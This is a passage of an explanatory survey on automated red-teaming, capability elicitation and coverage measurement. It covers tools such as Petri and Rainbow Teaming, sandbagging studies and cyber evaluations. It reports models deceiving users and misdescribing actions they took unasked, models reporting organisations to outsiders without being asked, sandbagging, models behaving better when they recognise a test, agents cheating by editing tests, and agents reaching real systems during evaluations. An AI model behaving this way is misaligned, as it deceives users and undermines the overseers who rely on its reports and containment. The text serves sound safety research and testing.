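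The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attacks written for the same instruction. If two out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight fail in the same way, they earn the same reward and the attacker learns nothing. An attacker therefore needs to succeed occasionally from the start, and Qwen3 succeeded fairly often because its instructions were already detailed.

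On goals from training, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the same model before training. On new goals, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% before training. The two pairs of figures come from different judges, so the 85% and 29.4% aren't directly comparable, but the improvement was clearly much smaller on new goals. A version trained against a different target succeeded 37.8% of the time on new goals.

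Some of the failures on new goals occurred because the large model had changed the goal so much while writing examples that the attacker attempted something the judge didn't check for. Both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero in those cases. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that people need to check the goal descriptions carefully.

Repetition was again a problem. Training didn't make the attacks more varied, and the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

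This approach looks promising for testers who need to move quickly to a new risk, but the final tests targeted only Qwen3 itself and a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Both are small open-weight models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the approach would work against systems like GPT-5.6.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains what it calls investigator agents on a similar principle. A human tester still chooses the behaviour, such as a harmful answer or a false claim, and decides how to recognise it. The investigator then writes prompts that are likely to produce that behaviour.

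### Keeping the best test of each kind

A program can also keep its tests varied without training an attacker. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid in which each row is a category of risk and each column is a style of attack. Each cell holds the best test found so far for that combination. The method adapts an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each type instead of only the best overall.

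Suppose the phone company uses a three-by-three grid. The numbers below are invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how bad the target's reply was. The arrows mark two cells that change during the example.

| Risk | Plain request | Role play | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals account data | 1 | 4 | 2 → 7 |
| Gives false billing advice | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Insults the customer | 1 | 6 | 1 → 4 |

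The program picks an existing test at random, say the one for false billing advice with claimed authority. It then picks a cell to improve, favouring those with low scores, such as account data with claimed authority, which has a score of 2. A language model rewrites the test to fit that cell. The target's reply to the new test scores 7, so the new test replaces the one that scored 2.

In the next round, the program rewrites the role-play test for insults so that it seeks account data instead. The reply scores 3, lower than the 4 already in that cell, so the program discards the new test. In the third round, it starts from the test that scored 7 and rewrites it to provoke an insult. The reply scores 4, so the new test replaces one that scored 1.

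If the company counts a score of 5 or more as a failure, the grid now holds three failures instead of two. A program that kept only the nine highest-scoring tests might eventually have filled its list with variations on the test that scored 7. The grid has only one place for that test, but the program can still use it as a starting point for tests in other cells.

Samvelyan and colleagues have a judge compare the replies to two tests directly, several times and in both orders, and keep the test favoured by the majority of comparisons. They prefer this to scoring each test because scores have a maximum, and once a test reaches it, no later test can score higher. They also discard new tests that are too similar to the ones they came from.

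The grid had 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten risks with ten styles. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the stored tests drew unsafe replies from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The figure was 98% for two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the best test the program found for each cell and leave out most of the 2,000 candidates, so they are much closer to the share of goals met than to the share of attempts that succeeded.

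The researchers also compared the method with simpler versions. One wrote new tests from scratch instead of adapting stored ones, and another adapted tests only within their own cells. Both did worse, which supports the idea that a test for one risk can be a useful starting point for another. Retraining a model on the tests made it more resistant to attacks it hadn't seen, including further rounds of the same search.

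The original grid keeps only one test per cell, even when several expose different problems. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps multiple tests in each cell. Against the model Ministral, it produced 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. Across twelve models, its average success rate was 81.1%, slightly higher than that of a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo, and it took 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

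Archive search doesn't require anyone to train an attacker, but it does require people to describe the space to search. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the risks and styles, wrote examples for every style by hand and wrote the judge's instructions. If the phone company leaves a risk out of the rows, the program will never set out to test it, however long it runs. (How much of the possible space such a grid covers is a separate question.)

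### Agents that run whole conversations

Some failures only appear when a model has tools, reads files and works on a task over many steps. Testing for these by hand requires building a convincing environment, which often takes longer than the test itself. Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025) uses an *auditing agent*, a model that plans and conducts the test conversation, to do most of this work.

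A person starts by writing a *seed instruction*, usually a paragraph that describes a situation and what to look for. For a phone company, it might describe a customer who wants a former partner's new address and an assistant with access to the account system. The auditing agent writes the assistant's instructions, plays the customer and simulates the account system, making up records when the target model calls the lookup tool.

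If the target refuses, the agent can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. It can also write the start of a reply for the target to continue, if the target's developer allows this. A judge then scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10 on each of many qualities, such as deception of the user. The judge picks out quotations before writing its summary, which Anthropic found made it much less likely to invent details.

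The agent needed a lot of adjustment before it tested competently. Early versions asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or badgered the target until it did something it would never have done unprompted. Some models were also poor auditors. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one incorrectly formatted tool call in about 30%.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each served as auditor, which gave 555 transcripts for each target, or 7,770 in total. The same five models each judged every transcript, partly to limit the influence of any one model's biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest on most measures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

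These scores are only useful for comparing models, because a model's average depends on how many seed instructions invite the behaviour being scored. Anthropic chose the instructions to cover a wide range rather than to match ordinary use. Anthropic calls the exercise a pilot, which seems right for a set of 111 situations.

In one part of the pilot, which went beyond scoring, the auditing agent put models inside fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models reported the organisation to outsiders without being asked. Researchers read the transcripts and tested their guesses about the causes by changing one factor at a time. Models were more likely to report when they were acting on their own instead of answering to a user, and when the organisation's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing.

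The models also sometimes reported harmless behaviour. In one version, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and according to the files, this was safe but everyone should keep quiet about it. This suggests the models were partly responding to a familiar story pattern. A success rate alone wouldn't have revealed this, and researchers would have needed far longer to build the variations by hand.

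In the one direct comparison Anthropic gives, an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. The researchers already knew what they wanted the second time, so the usual time saving is probably smaller.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

Details in a simulated conversation can reveal that it is a test. Petri's auditing agents used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a collection of real chats, and asked almost six times as many questions per message. Other clues included emails dated before the target model's training ended. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the results may look too reassuring.

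Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions to include more background, since the agent tended to fill gaps with unlikely details. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test fell by a median of 47%. A model that had mentioned it in 20% of conversations would now do so in about 11%. (This only counts models that put their suspicion into words, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about the rest.)

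To make the scenarios more realistic and the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, the researchers surrounded those opportunities with ordinary material and moved them later in the conversation. Some models then missed them entirely, which may be the only reason they took fewer drastic actions without being asked.

The same release expanded the library to 181 seed instructions. New instructions covered situations such as several AI agents colluding, or a model holding private information that could clear someone of blame. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best of the models tested at the time. Grok 4 had an especially high rate of deception, often because it took an action nobody had requested and then misdescribed it.

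Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that Anthropic had handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, alongside the release of version 3.0. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that others would trust its results. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

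AISI's red team now helps develop Petri, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version. Petri comes with more than 170 seed instructions and 38 qualities for the judge to score. Running all the seed instructions, with up to 30 turns each, typically takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount in model fees. The documentation recommends starting with a handful. The realism check is off by default, which is easy to overlook when comparing results.

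Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on called Dish, which aims to make tests more realistic by running the model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the product's actual instructions and tools. This should give a better picture of how that product behaves, but the auditing agent can no longer write the instructions and tools itself, which limits the situations it can set up.

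### From a broad search to a specific one

Petri is designed to look for many kinds of behaviour at once. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, is for testers who already know which behaviour worries them and need more tests of it, and a way to repeat the measurement on the next model. The user chooses a behaviour, and Bloom generates a suite of tests for it. Bloom is now part of Petri 3.0, so Petri's auditing agent can run the tests.

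Meridian Labs recommends Petri for exploration and Bloom for reproducible measurement of a single behaviour. For example, someone at the phone company might find with Petri that the chat accepts claims about family relationships too readily. She could then use Bloom to generate a test suite for this weakness and rerun the suite after each update.

Petri's agent improvises a conversation, while Dreadnode's, described by Dheekonda and colleagues, draws on a library of ready-made attacks. The library helps a tester who knows what she wants to test but doesn't know the software or the research literature, but the results depend heavily on what it contains.

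Dreadnode extended its red-teaming software in October to include *white-box* attacks, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). These attacks use a model's internal workings to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to succeed. The user has to supply an open-weight model as a stand-in for the target. Attacks found on the stand-in may also work on a closed model, but a tester still has to try them there.

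People supply the test ideas for all of these agents. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at turning one seed instruction into many variations. It reports that most of the work on new seeds for Petri 2.0 went into thinking of behaviours worth testing, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Researchers then tried the seeds on several models, read the transcripts and rewrote any seeds that had misled the auditing agent.

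## How capability elicitation can be automated

A program can search for a model's best performance much as it searches for failures. A red-teaming program mainly changes the messages it sends to the model, but an elicitation program can also change the model's tools, the number of attempts the model gets, and the model itself.

Capability elicitation also differs from red teaming in that it requires finding only one set-up that works well, whereas red teamers want to find many different failures.

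### Elicitation as a search

Suppose $c$ is a complete set-up: a prompt, a scaffold, a set of tools, an amount of *test-time compute* (the computing power the model uses while it works on a task), and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Let $\mu(c,x)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that the model gets on task $x$ with that set-up. Elicitation is then the problem

$$\max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(c,x)\big] \quad \text{while spending at most } B,$$

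where $\mathcal{T}$ is the kind of task the tester cares about and $B$ is her budget. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem this way for prompts and weights, with $B$ as a limit on the number of runs. The tester who raised her coding model from 30 solved tasks to 62 did a tiny version of this search by hand, with three set-ups.

### Prompts

GEPA is a program that improves prompts. It starts with a simple prompt and a set of tasks that it can score automatically. In each round, it takes a prompt from its collection, runs the model with that prompt on a few tasks, and gives a language model the transcripts, scores and any error messages. The language model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to the collection and scores it on a larger set.

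One task was to answer questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single line that told the model to produce a query. GEPA's much longer version told the model not to rephrase the original question, and to look for whatever the first document had left out. For example, if that document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

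GEPA keeps every prompt that gets the top score on at least one task and chooses from these which to improve, instead of always working on the best one. This idea comes from the same line of research as the grid in *Rainbow Teaming*. On four benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 8B by 12.4 points, while a version that always improved the leading prompt gained 6.1 points because it soon got stuck. Variety therefore helps in elicitation too, where it is a way to find a single good set-up.

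GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across the study's six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 runs per benchmark. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached only 48.9 with 24,000 runs, although it did better than GEPA on one set of competition mathematics problems. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 53.0 to 62.0. This suggests that a user with little money could tune prompts on a cheap model and then use them on a better one.

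Agrawal and colleagues also used the program to search for prompts that made a model perform worse. It added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to some ordinary instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's score on the mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its answers with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The result shows that a low score can be a poor measure of a model's ability, although a tester is unlikely to write that exact prompt by accident.

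### Repeated attempts and longer runs

A program can also give the model more attempts at a task, or more steps in each attempt. This works best if the program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Cyber tasks are often suitable because many follow the *capture-the-flag* format, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied what an attacker could gain from this and other techniques. They ran each task 12 times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed. If $c$ of the 12 runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

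$$1 - \binom{12-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{12}{k}.$$

With three successes, for example, a single attempt has a 25% chance and four attempts have about a 75% chance.

More attempts helped on all three sets of tasks tested, and so did raising the maximum number of steps from 10 to 30, but each further increase helped less. Agents often got stuck repeating the same command. Long runs can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once.

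Changing the prompt between attempts solved more tasks than simply trying again. After each failure, the model read the transcript and added advice to the prompt for its next attempt. This took only one extra call to the model per attempt.

How many times an attacker can try depends on the target. Someone who has copied a program to her own computer can attack it as often as she likes, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate assessments for targets that an attacker can reset and targets that she can't. For targets she can't reset, only the success rate of the first attempt matters.

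### Scaffolds and tools

A program can automate scaffold design by showing a language model earlier scaffolds and their scores, then prompting it to write a better one. Wei and colleagues did this with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which both designed the scaffolds and worked inside them. It produced scaffolds that solved more tasks on the first attempt than the initial one did. However, scores varied widely from round to round, probably because the model was given only the share of tasks each scaffold had solved. GEPA provides more feedback by including transcripts and error messages.

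Tools can also make a large difference. In an early experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD chip and could revise each one up to ten times. Its programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. When GPT-4o could also search technical manuals, this rose to 16.3%. With prompts from GEPA and no search tool, it reached 30.5%, but GEPA had tuned those prompts on the same programs used for scoring. The last figure shows how much a determined user could get from GPT-4o on those programs, and it may not hold for new ones.

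### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further. The training examples can be correct solutions from a person or a stronger model, or the model's own successes. Wei and colleagues used the model's own successes. They ran their agent once on each of 54 practice tasks and trained the model on the 33 successful transcripts. After five passes through the transcripts, the model did better on 36 new tasks, whether it had one attempt or several. Ten passes made its answers less varied, so it gained less from extra attempts.

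Demonstrations from a stronger model can have a much larger effect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a single correct solution to a capture-the-flag task, and its success rate on such tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. This was an unusually favourable case because researchers had trained the model to hide some of its hacking ability.

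### What a small budget can buy

Wei and colleagues compared their techniques under a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100 (a high-end Nvidia chip), at a cost of less than $36. Without these techniques, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks on its first attempt. The best technique, changing the prompt between attempts, raised this by more than 40%, to above 81%. Some of the gain comes from making more attempts, because the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts worked.

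Fine-tuning and scaffold design were less attractive on this budget because an attacker has to collect practice tasks and then test many versions. They matter more if the attacker gets only one chance at the real target.

The study shows how much an evaluation can miss when it leaves these techniques out. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier benchmarks and assessments, including those published by OpenAI for o3 and by Anthropic for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most gave the model repeated attempts, but none used automatic prompt refinement, self-training or scaffold design. The study can't show how dangerous a current agent would be, because the tasks came from a competition for high-school students and the model is far behind today's best.

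### Scoring on new tasks

A program that tries many set-ups will find some that do well by luck. Suppose a tester uses a program to try each of 50 prompts on 20 programming tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. The model will solve 10 tasks per prompt on average, but with the best of the 50 prompts it will typically solve about 15. The tester might report that prompt tuning had raised the score from 50% to 75%. If she tried the winning prompt on 20 new tasks, the model would solve about 10.

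This is *overfitting*, which means the program has adapted to the particular tasks it saw instead of getting better at that kind of task. More tasks would reduce the problem. With 200 tasks, the best of 50 useless prompts would score about 58%. The usual remedy is to set some tasks aside before the search begins and use them only for the final score. If the tester looks at that score, revises the prompt to improve it and scores it on the same tasks again, she has started to tune on them too.

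Overfitting may explain some odd results in the GEPA study. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.9 to 28.2. GEPA always returns the prompt with the best score on its selection tasks, and the original prompt is one of the candidates. The winner must therefore have matched or beaten the original there, even though it did much worse on the final test. (The final test may also have contained different kinds of instructions, which would cause a similar drop.)

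AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments covers both problems. It includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test answers out of the tuning data, and properly handling differences between the tuning and test tasks. The researchers also report failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Held-out tests don't suit every threat model. An attacker targeting one company doesn't need her prompt to work anywhere else, and if she can practise on a copy of the company's system, she can tune the prompt to it as much as she likes. A tester with this threat model should let the program tune its prompts to the target system too, and report the result as success against a known target.

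### When to stop

An automated search still gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and it doesn't show how much better an untried set-up might do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) points out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might bring it out.

There is also no natural point at which to stop looking. Google DeepMind described the right amount of elicitation effort as an open question in 2025. A tester can still make a better decision if she plots the score against the effort spent. With repeated attempts, the share of tasks solved often follows a curve of roughly the form

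$$R(k) \approx e^{-a k^{-b}},$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that the tester estimates from her results. Suppose $a = 0.545$ and $b = 0.5$, and that she has 100 tasks at $10 per attempt.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | | |
| 4 | 76% | 18 points | $3,000 |
| 16 | 87% | 11 points | $12,000 |
| 64 | 93% | 6 points | $48,000 |

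The first 18 points cost about $170 each, and the last 6 cost $8,000 each. The tester might decide in advance to stop when quadrupling the effort adds less than 5 points, or when she has spent as much as the attacker in her threat model could afford. The second rule is closer to the EU Code's requirement to match the people likely to misuse the model. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

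A flat curve shows only that one technique has stopped raising the score. In the Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues, refining the prompt solved tasks that the same number of attempts without refinement had missed. A tester should therefore try a different technique before stopping, or offer outsiders a bounty for beating the score. The formula is also unreliable far beyond the data, since it implies that the model would solve every task given enough attempts.

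Sandbagging makes a flat curve especially misleading. If a model consistently answers as a weaker model would, its score can level off well below its real ability. Researchers have studied this by building models whose hidden ability they already know.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Because they could measure that ability by using the password, they could tell how much of it they had failed to recover.

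Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked didn't help much.

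The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than the weaker one but often well below its own full ability. This would be a serious problem for a model better than any human expert, since nobody could write demonstrations at its level.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct answers but doesn't need demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never got an answer right. A model that hid its ability completely would produce no correct answers for the training to reinforce.

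Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own, because a simple password rule may be easy to train away. In a small-scale test, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

### AISI's sandbagging games

Taylor and colleagues made the test more realistic by adding an opponent. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar, which underperformed on almost everything, and Oak, which did so only on capture-the-flag tasks. Both came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and imitated an 8-billion-parameter one. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives,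 to arouse suspicion.

The second team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and declared only Cedar of the five fit for release. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two out of five correctly.

| Technique | Cedar, which hid most abilities | Oak, which hid only hacking ability |
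|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, with help from AI agents | Found nothing suspicious | Found suspicious failures, but no proof |
| Trying different prompts | Smaller gains than in some harmless models | Gained 8 points on hacking tasks |
| Training on one correct solution to the same kind of task | Recovered the full hidden ability | Recovered it, in tests after the game |
| Training on a different task | Recovered much of it | Missed it |
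| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain |

The team would probably have caught Oak if there had been time to train it on a capture-the-flag solution. Training the models not to refuse may have failed because both sandbaggers were giving wrong answers that looked like real mistakes, rather than refusing.

Prompting misled the team more than anything else. The team tried ordinary techniques as well as prompts that shouldn't improve an honest model, including Bible verses, and expected only sandbagging models to show large gains. But honest models improved too, and different models responded to different prompts. AI agents that compared transcripts also readily mistook odd but harmless behaviour for deception.

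Training on one correct solution can make a harmless model look like a sandbagger, because it can raise scores even when there is no sandbagging to remove. Oak gained about 35 points from this training but only 13 from its password, so the training did more than remove the sandbagging. Some harmless models also improved by 10 points on ordinary benchmarks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% by overfitting. Their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by replaying the demonstration.

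These false alarms matter if the tester wants to know whether a model is hiding something, but much less if she only wants to measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, even though they can't yet detect it reliably. This seems sensible, but the games included only a handful of models, all with built-in rules for when to underperform, and every evaluation had clear right answers. Demonstrations would be harder to write and score for a task like planning a long research project.

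### Switching off parts of a model

A newer approach works on the model's internals. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. They told four open-weight models either to answer questions correctly or to sandbag by answering incorrectly, and recorded which heads tended to be active together. When the models sandbagged, heads within the same group became less closely linked.

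The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. All four models answered more questions correctly despite the instruction to fail, and the gains were larger than the average gain from switching off the same number of random heads. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

This is quicker than fine-tuning and doesn't need demonstrations. However, the method finds the right heads by comparing honest behaviour with sandbagging, and a tester who only suspects a model of sandbagging may have no honest behaviour to compare. Niyigaba and colleagues also applied their idea to two fine-tuned models from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a study in which researchers built models with hidden abilities to compare elicitation techniques. One is password-locked, and the other hides its ability with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts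 a model's internal representations. The team reports that information about the heads also improved existing elicitation methods.

### Searching for new tasks

Unlike the methods so far, which vary the set-up on fixed tasks, *task elicitation* looks for new tasks that a model can't do. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's answers to an existing benchmark. A second model analyses the first model's mistakes, proposes a possible weakness and writes new questions to test for it. The program keeps a varied set of difficult questions that the first model answers wrongly, then groups them to describe what that model gets wrong.

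They found hundreds of weaknesses in models from 2024 and early 2025. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was more likely to accept a false claim when the prompt repeated it several times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overestimated how closely progress in quantum computing is connected to progress towards human-level AI. Reading the target's reasoning helped the second model write harder legal questions, but it didn't help it write questions that led to false claims.

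Weaker models usually failed the questions that a strong model failed, so testers can reuse some of those questions. Because the program deliberately looks for failures, Brown and colleagues use the questions to describe weaknesses rather than to calculate a score. A tester could use those descriptions to decide where elicitation is worth the effort, since a weakness may disappear with a better prompt or a suitable tool.

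### How little elicitation most papers report

Many published evaluations use hardly any of these techniques. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the tested models with the best one available at the time, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.5 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

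Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the auditors had to estimate it, which makes the size of the gap uncertain. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. The evidence about set-ups is clearer. Only 21% of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on, yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

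Small shortcomings in a set-up can compound. If nine choices each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ remains. This figure illustrates the risk but isn't an estimate, because real choices aren't independent. A good scaffold, for example, can make up for a poor prompt. Prompt optimisers could help researchers who know their own field but not elicitation. They can't help if the researchers are testing an old model, and starting with a newer one would often take less effort.

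### Cheating and containment

A program that searches for prompts that maximise a score will also reward a model for cheating. If a prompt makes an agent more likely to edit the test instead of fixing the code, and the scoring software doesn't detect this, the program will keep that prompt.

METR's 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can matter. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it couldn't have cheated. More elicitation wouldn't settle which estimate to use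 until METR had fixed the tasks or decided how to count the cheating.

Containment is the other problem, because elicitation gives agents better tools, more time and more attempts, which makes mistakes in the test environment more dangerous. Agents at AISI and at least one other organisation reached real systems during cyber evaluations in 2026, and some organisations halted evaluations while they strengthened isolation and monitoring. These protections add to the cost of a search, because each of its thousands of runs needs them.

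Stricter containment can also lower the score. The simplest precaution is to cut off internet access, but this removes a tool that a real attacker would have. Taylor and colleagues, for instance, left out 22 of the 100 tasks in their capture-the-flag benchmark because those tasks needed the internet. To include such tasks safely, testers have to build convincing imitations of the websites and services involved, or allow limited internet access and monitor it closely.

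## Measuring how much has been searched

*Coverage* is the share of a stated space of risks, users and situations that the tests have examined. The company with the general-purpose assistant had 72,000 combinations of risk, language, tools and other settings to cover. A program that sends a million rewordings of one English question with the same settings examines one combination, or about 0.0014% of the space. Testing 7,200 combinations once each would examine 10% of the space with less than 1% as many tests.

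Testing each combination once will usually miss a failure that happens only occasionally, so a developer who reports coverage should also report the number of tests per combination and what the space includes.

### Filled cells

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the search space into a grid, as in archive search, and count the cells the tests have filled. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a red-teaming program for AI agents, uses 9 categories of risk and 12 attack strategies, which gives 108 cells. Within its first 500 successful attacks, it had reached every risk and every strategy in both of its sets of tests, but it had filled only about 88% of the cells in one set and about 60% in the other. Counting risks and strategies separately would therefore miss many untested combinations.

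Some researchers count a cell only if an attack in it succeeds. *AutoPI* (2026), a program that looks for prompt injections, does this with a list of attack techniques. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) has a cell for each combination of 14 safety policies and 8 languages, and counts a cell only if its program finds more than 1,000 different successful prompts in 10,000 attempts.

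Hu and colleagues note that this kind of figure can be high either because the search is good or because the model is unsafe. A perfectly safe model would score zero however thoroughly somebody tested it. The phone company should therefore report the cells it tried separately from the cells where it found failures.

A count of filled cells also hides how unevenly the failures are spread. Suppose two programs each find 100 failures across four kinds of harm. One finds 25 of each kind, while the other finds 97 of one kind and one of each of the rest. Both have filled all four cells. *ASPIRE* (2026), another red-teaming program for agents, distinguishes such cases with measures that include the Gini–Simpson index,

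$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of failures in category $k$. The index is the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. It is 0.75 for the even program and about 0.06 for the other.

Coverage also depends on how fine the grid is. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) generates tests for 314 narrow categories of risk, whereas Hu and colleagues use 14 broad ones. A program could fill all 14 and leave most of the 314 empty. A company could also raise its coverage without running another test by merging untested rows with tested ones.

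### Distance between tests

Researchers can measure how much the tests differ without using a list of categories. They convert each test into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the average distance between pairs of embeddings.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used this measure to follow an attacker through training. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, once before training and again after each of 24 updates. Tava divided the average distance between attacks on the same request by its value before training, so a ratio of 1 means no change. By the last update, the ratio had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 in three training runs. Over the same period, the success rate of the attacker's first attempts rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so the success rate alone would not have revealed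 that the attacks were becoming more alike.

In two of the runs, the ratio rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before it fell, so an early check would have suggested that training made the attacks more varied. (Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the exact figures somewhat less reliable.)

The distance between attacks' embeddings is a poor measure of coverage. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks with distant embeddings don't necessarily use different styles or target different risks. For example, a tester could ask for a customer's address in a plain message and then in a poem about the sea. The embeddings would probably be far apart, but both prompts could expose the same leak.

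Average distance also can't show whether a whole kind of test is missing. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) uses 120 scenarios for each area it tests, and cites their low average similarity as part of its evidence for comprehensive coverage. Low similarity shows that the scenarios differ, but they could still leave out, say, every scenario involving a child. The researchers also sorted the scenarios by hand to balance the types of attack, which helps only with the types they thought of.

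Other researchers have tried to measure more important differences. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) compares each successful prompt with the most similar unsuccessful one and measures how varied the changes between them are. *RACC* (2026) measures how a set of prompts affects the target model's internal activity. Its coverage scores were higher for 100 prompts drawn from ten categories of harm than for 100 drawn from two, as they should be, but a tester needs access to the model's internals to use it.

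### Distinct failures and query budgets

A developer usually wants to know how many different problems there are, because each may need its own fix. For each policy and language, Hu and colleagues group up to 1,000 successful prompts by topic and count the topics. The task-elicitation program from Brown and colleagues describes hundreds of weaknesses, compared with fewer than ten from earlier methods. These counts depend on what the tester treats as a separate failure. If the phone company's chat leaks ten addresses after the same request for raw tool output, a tester could reasonably count one failure or ten.

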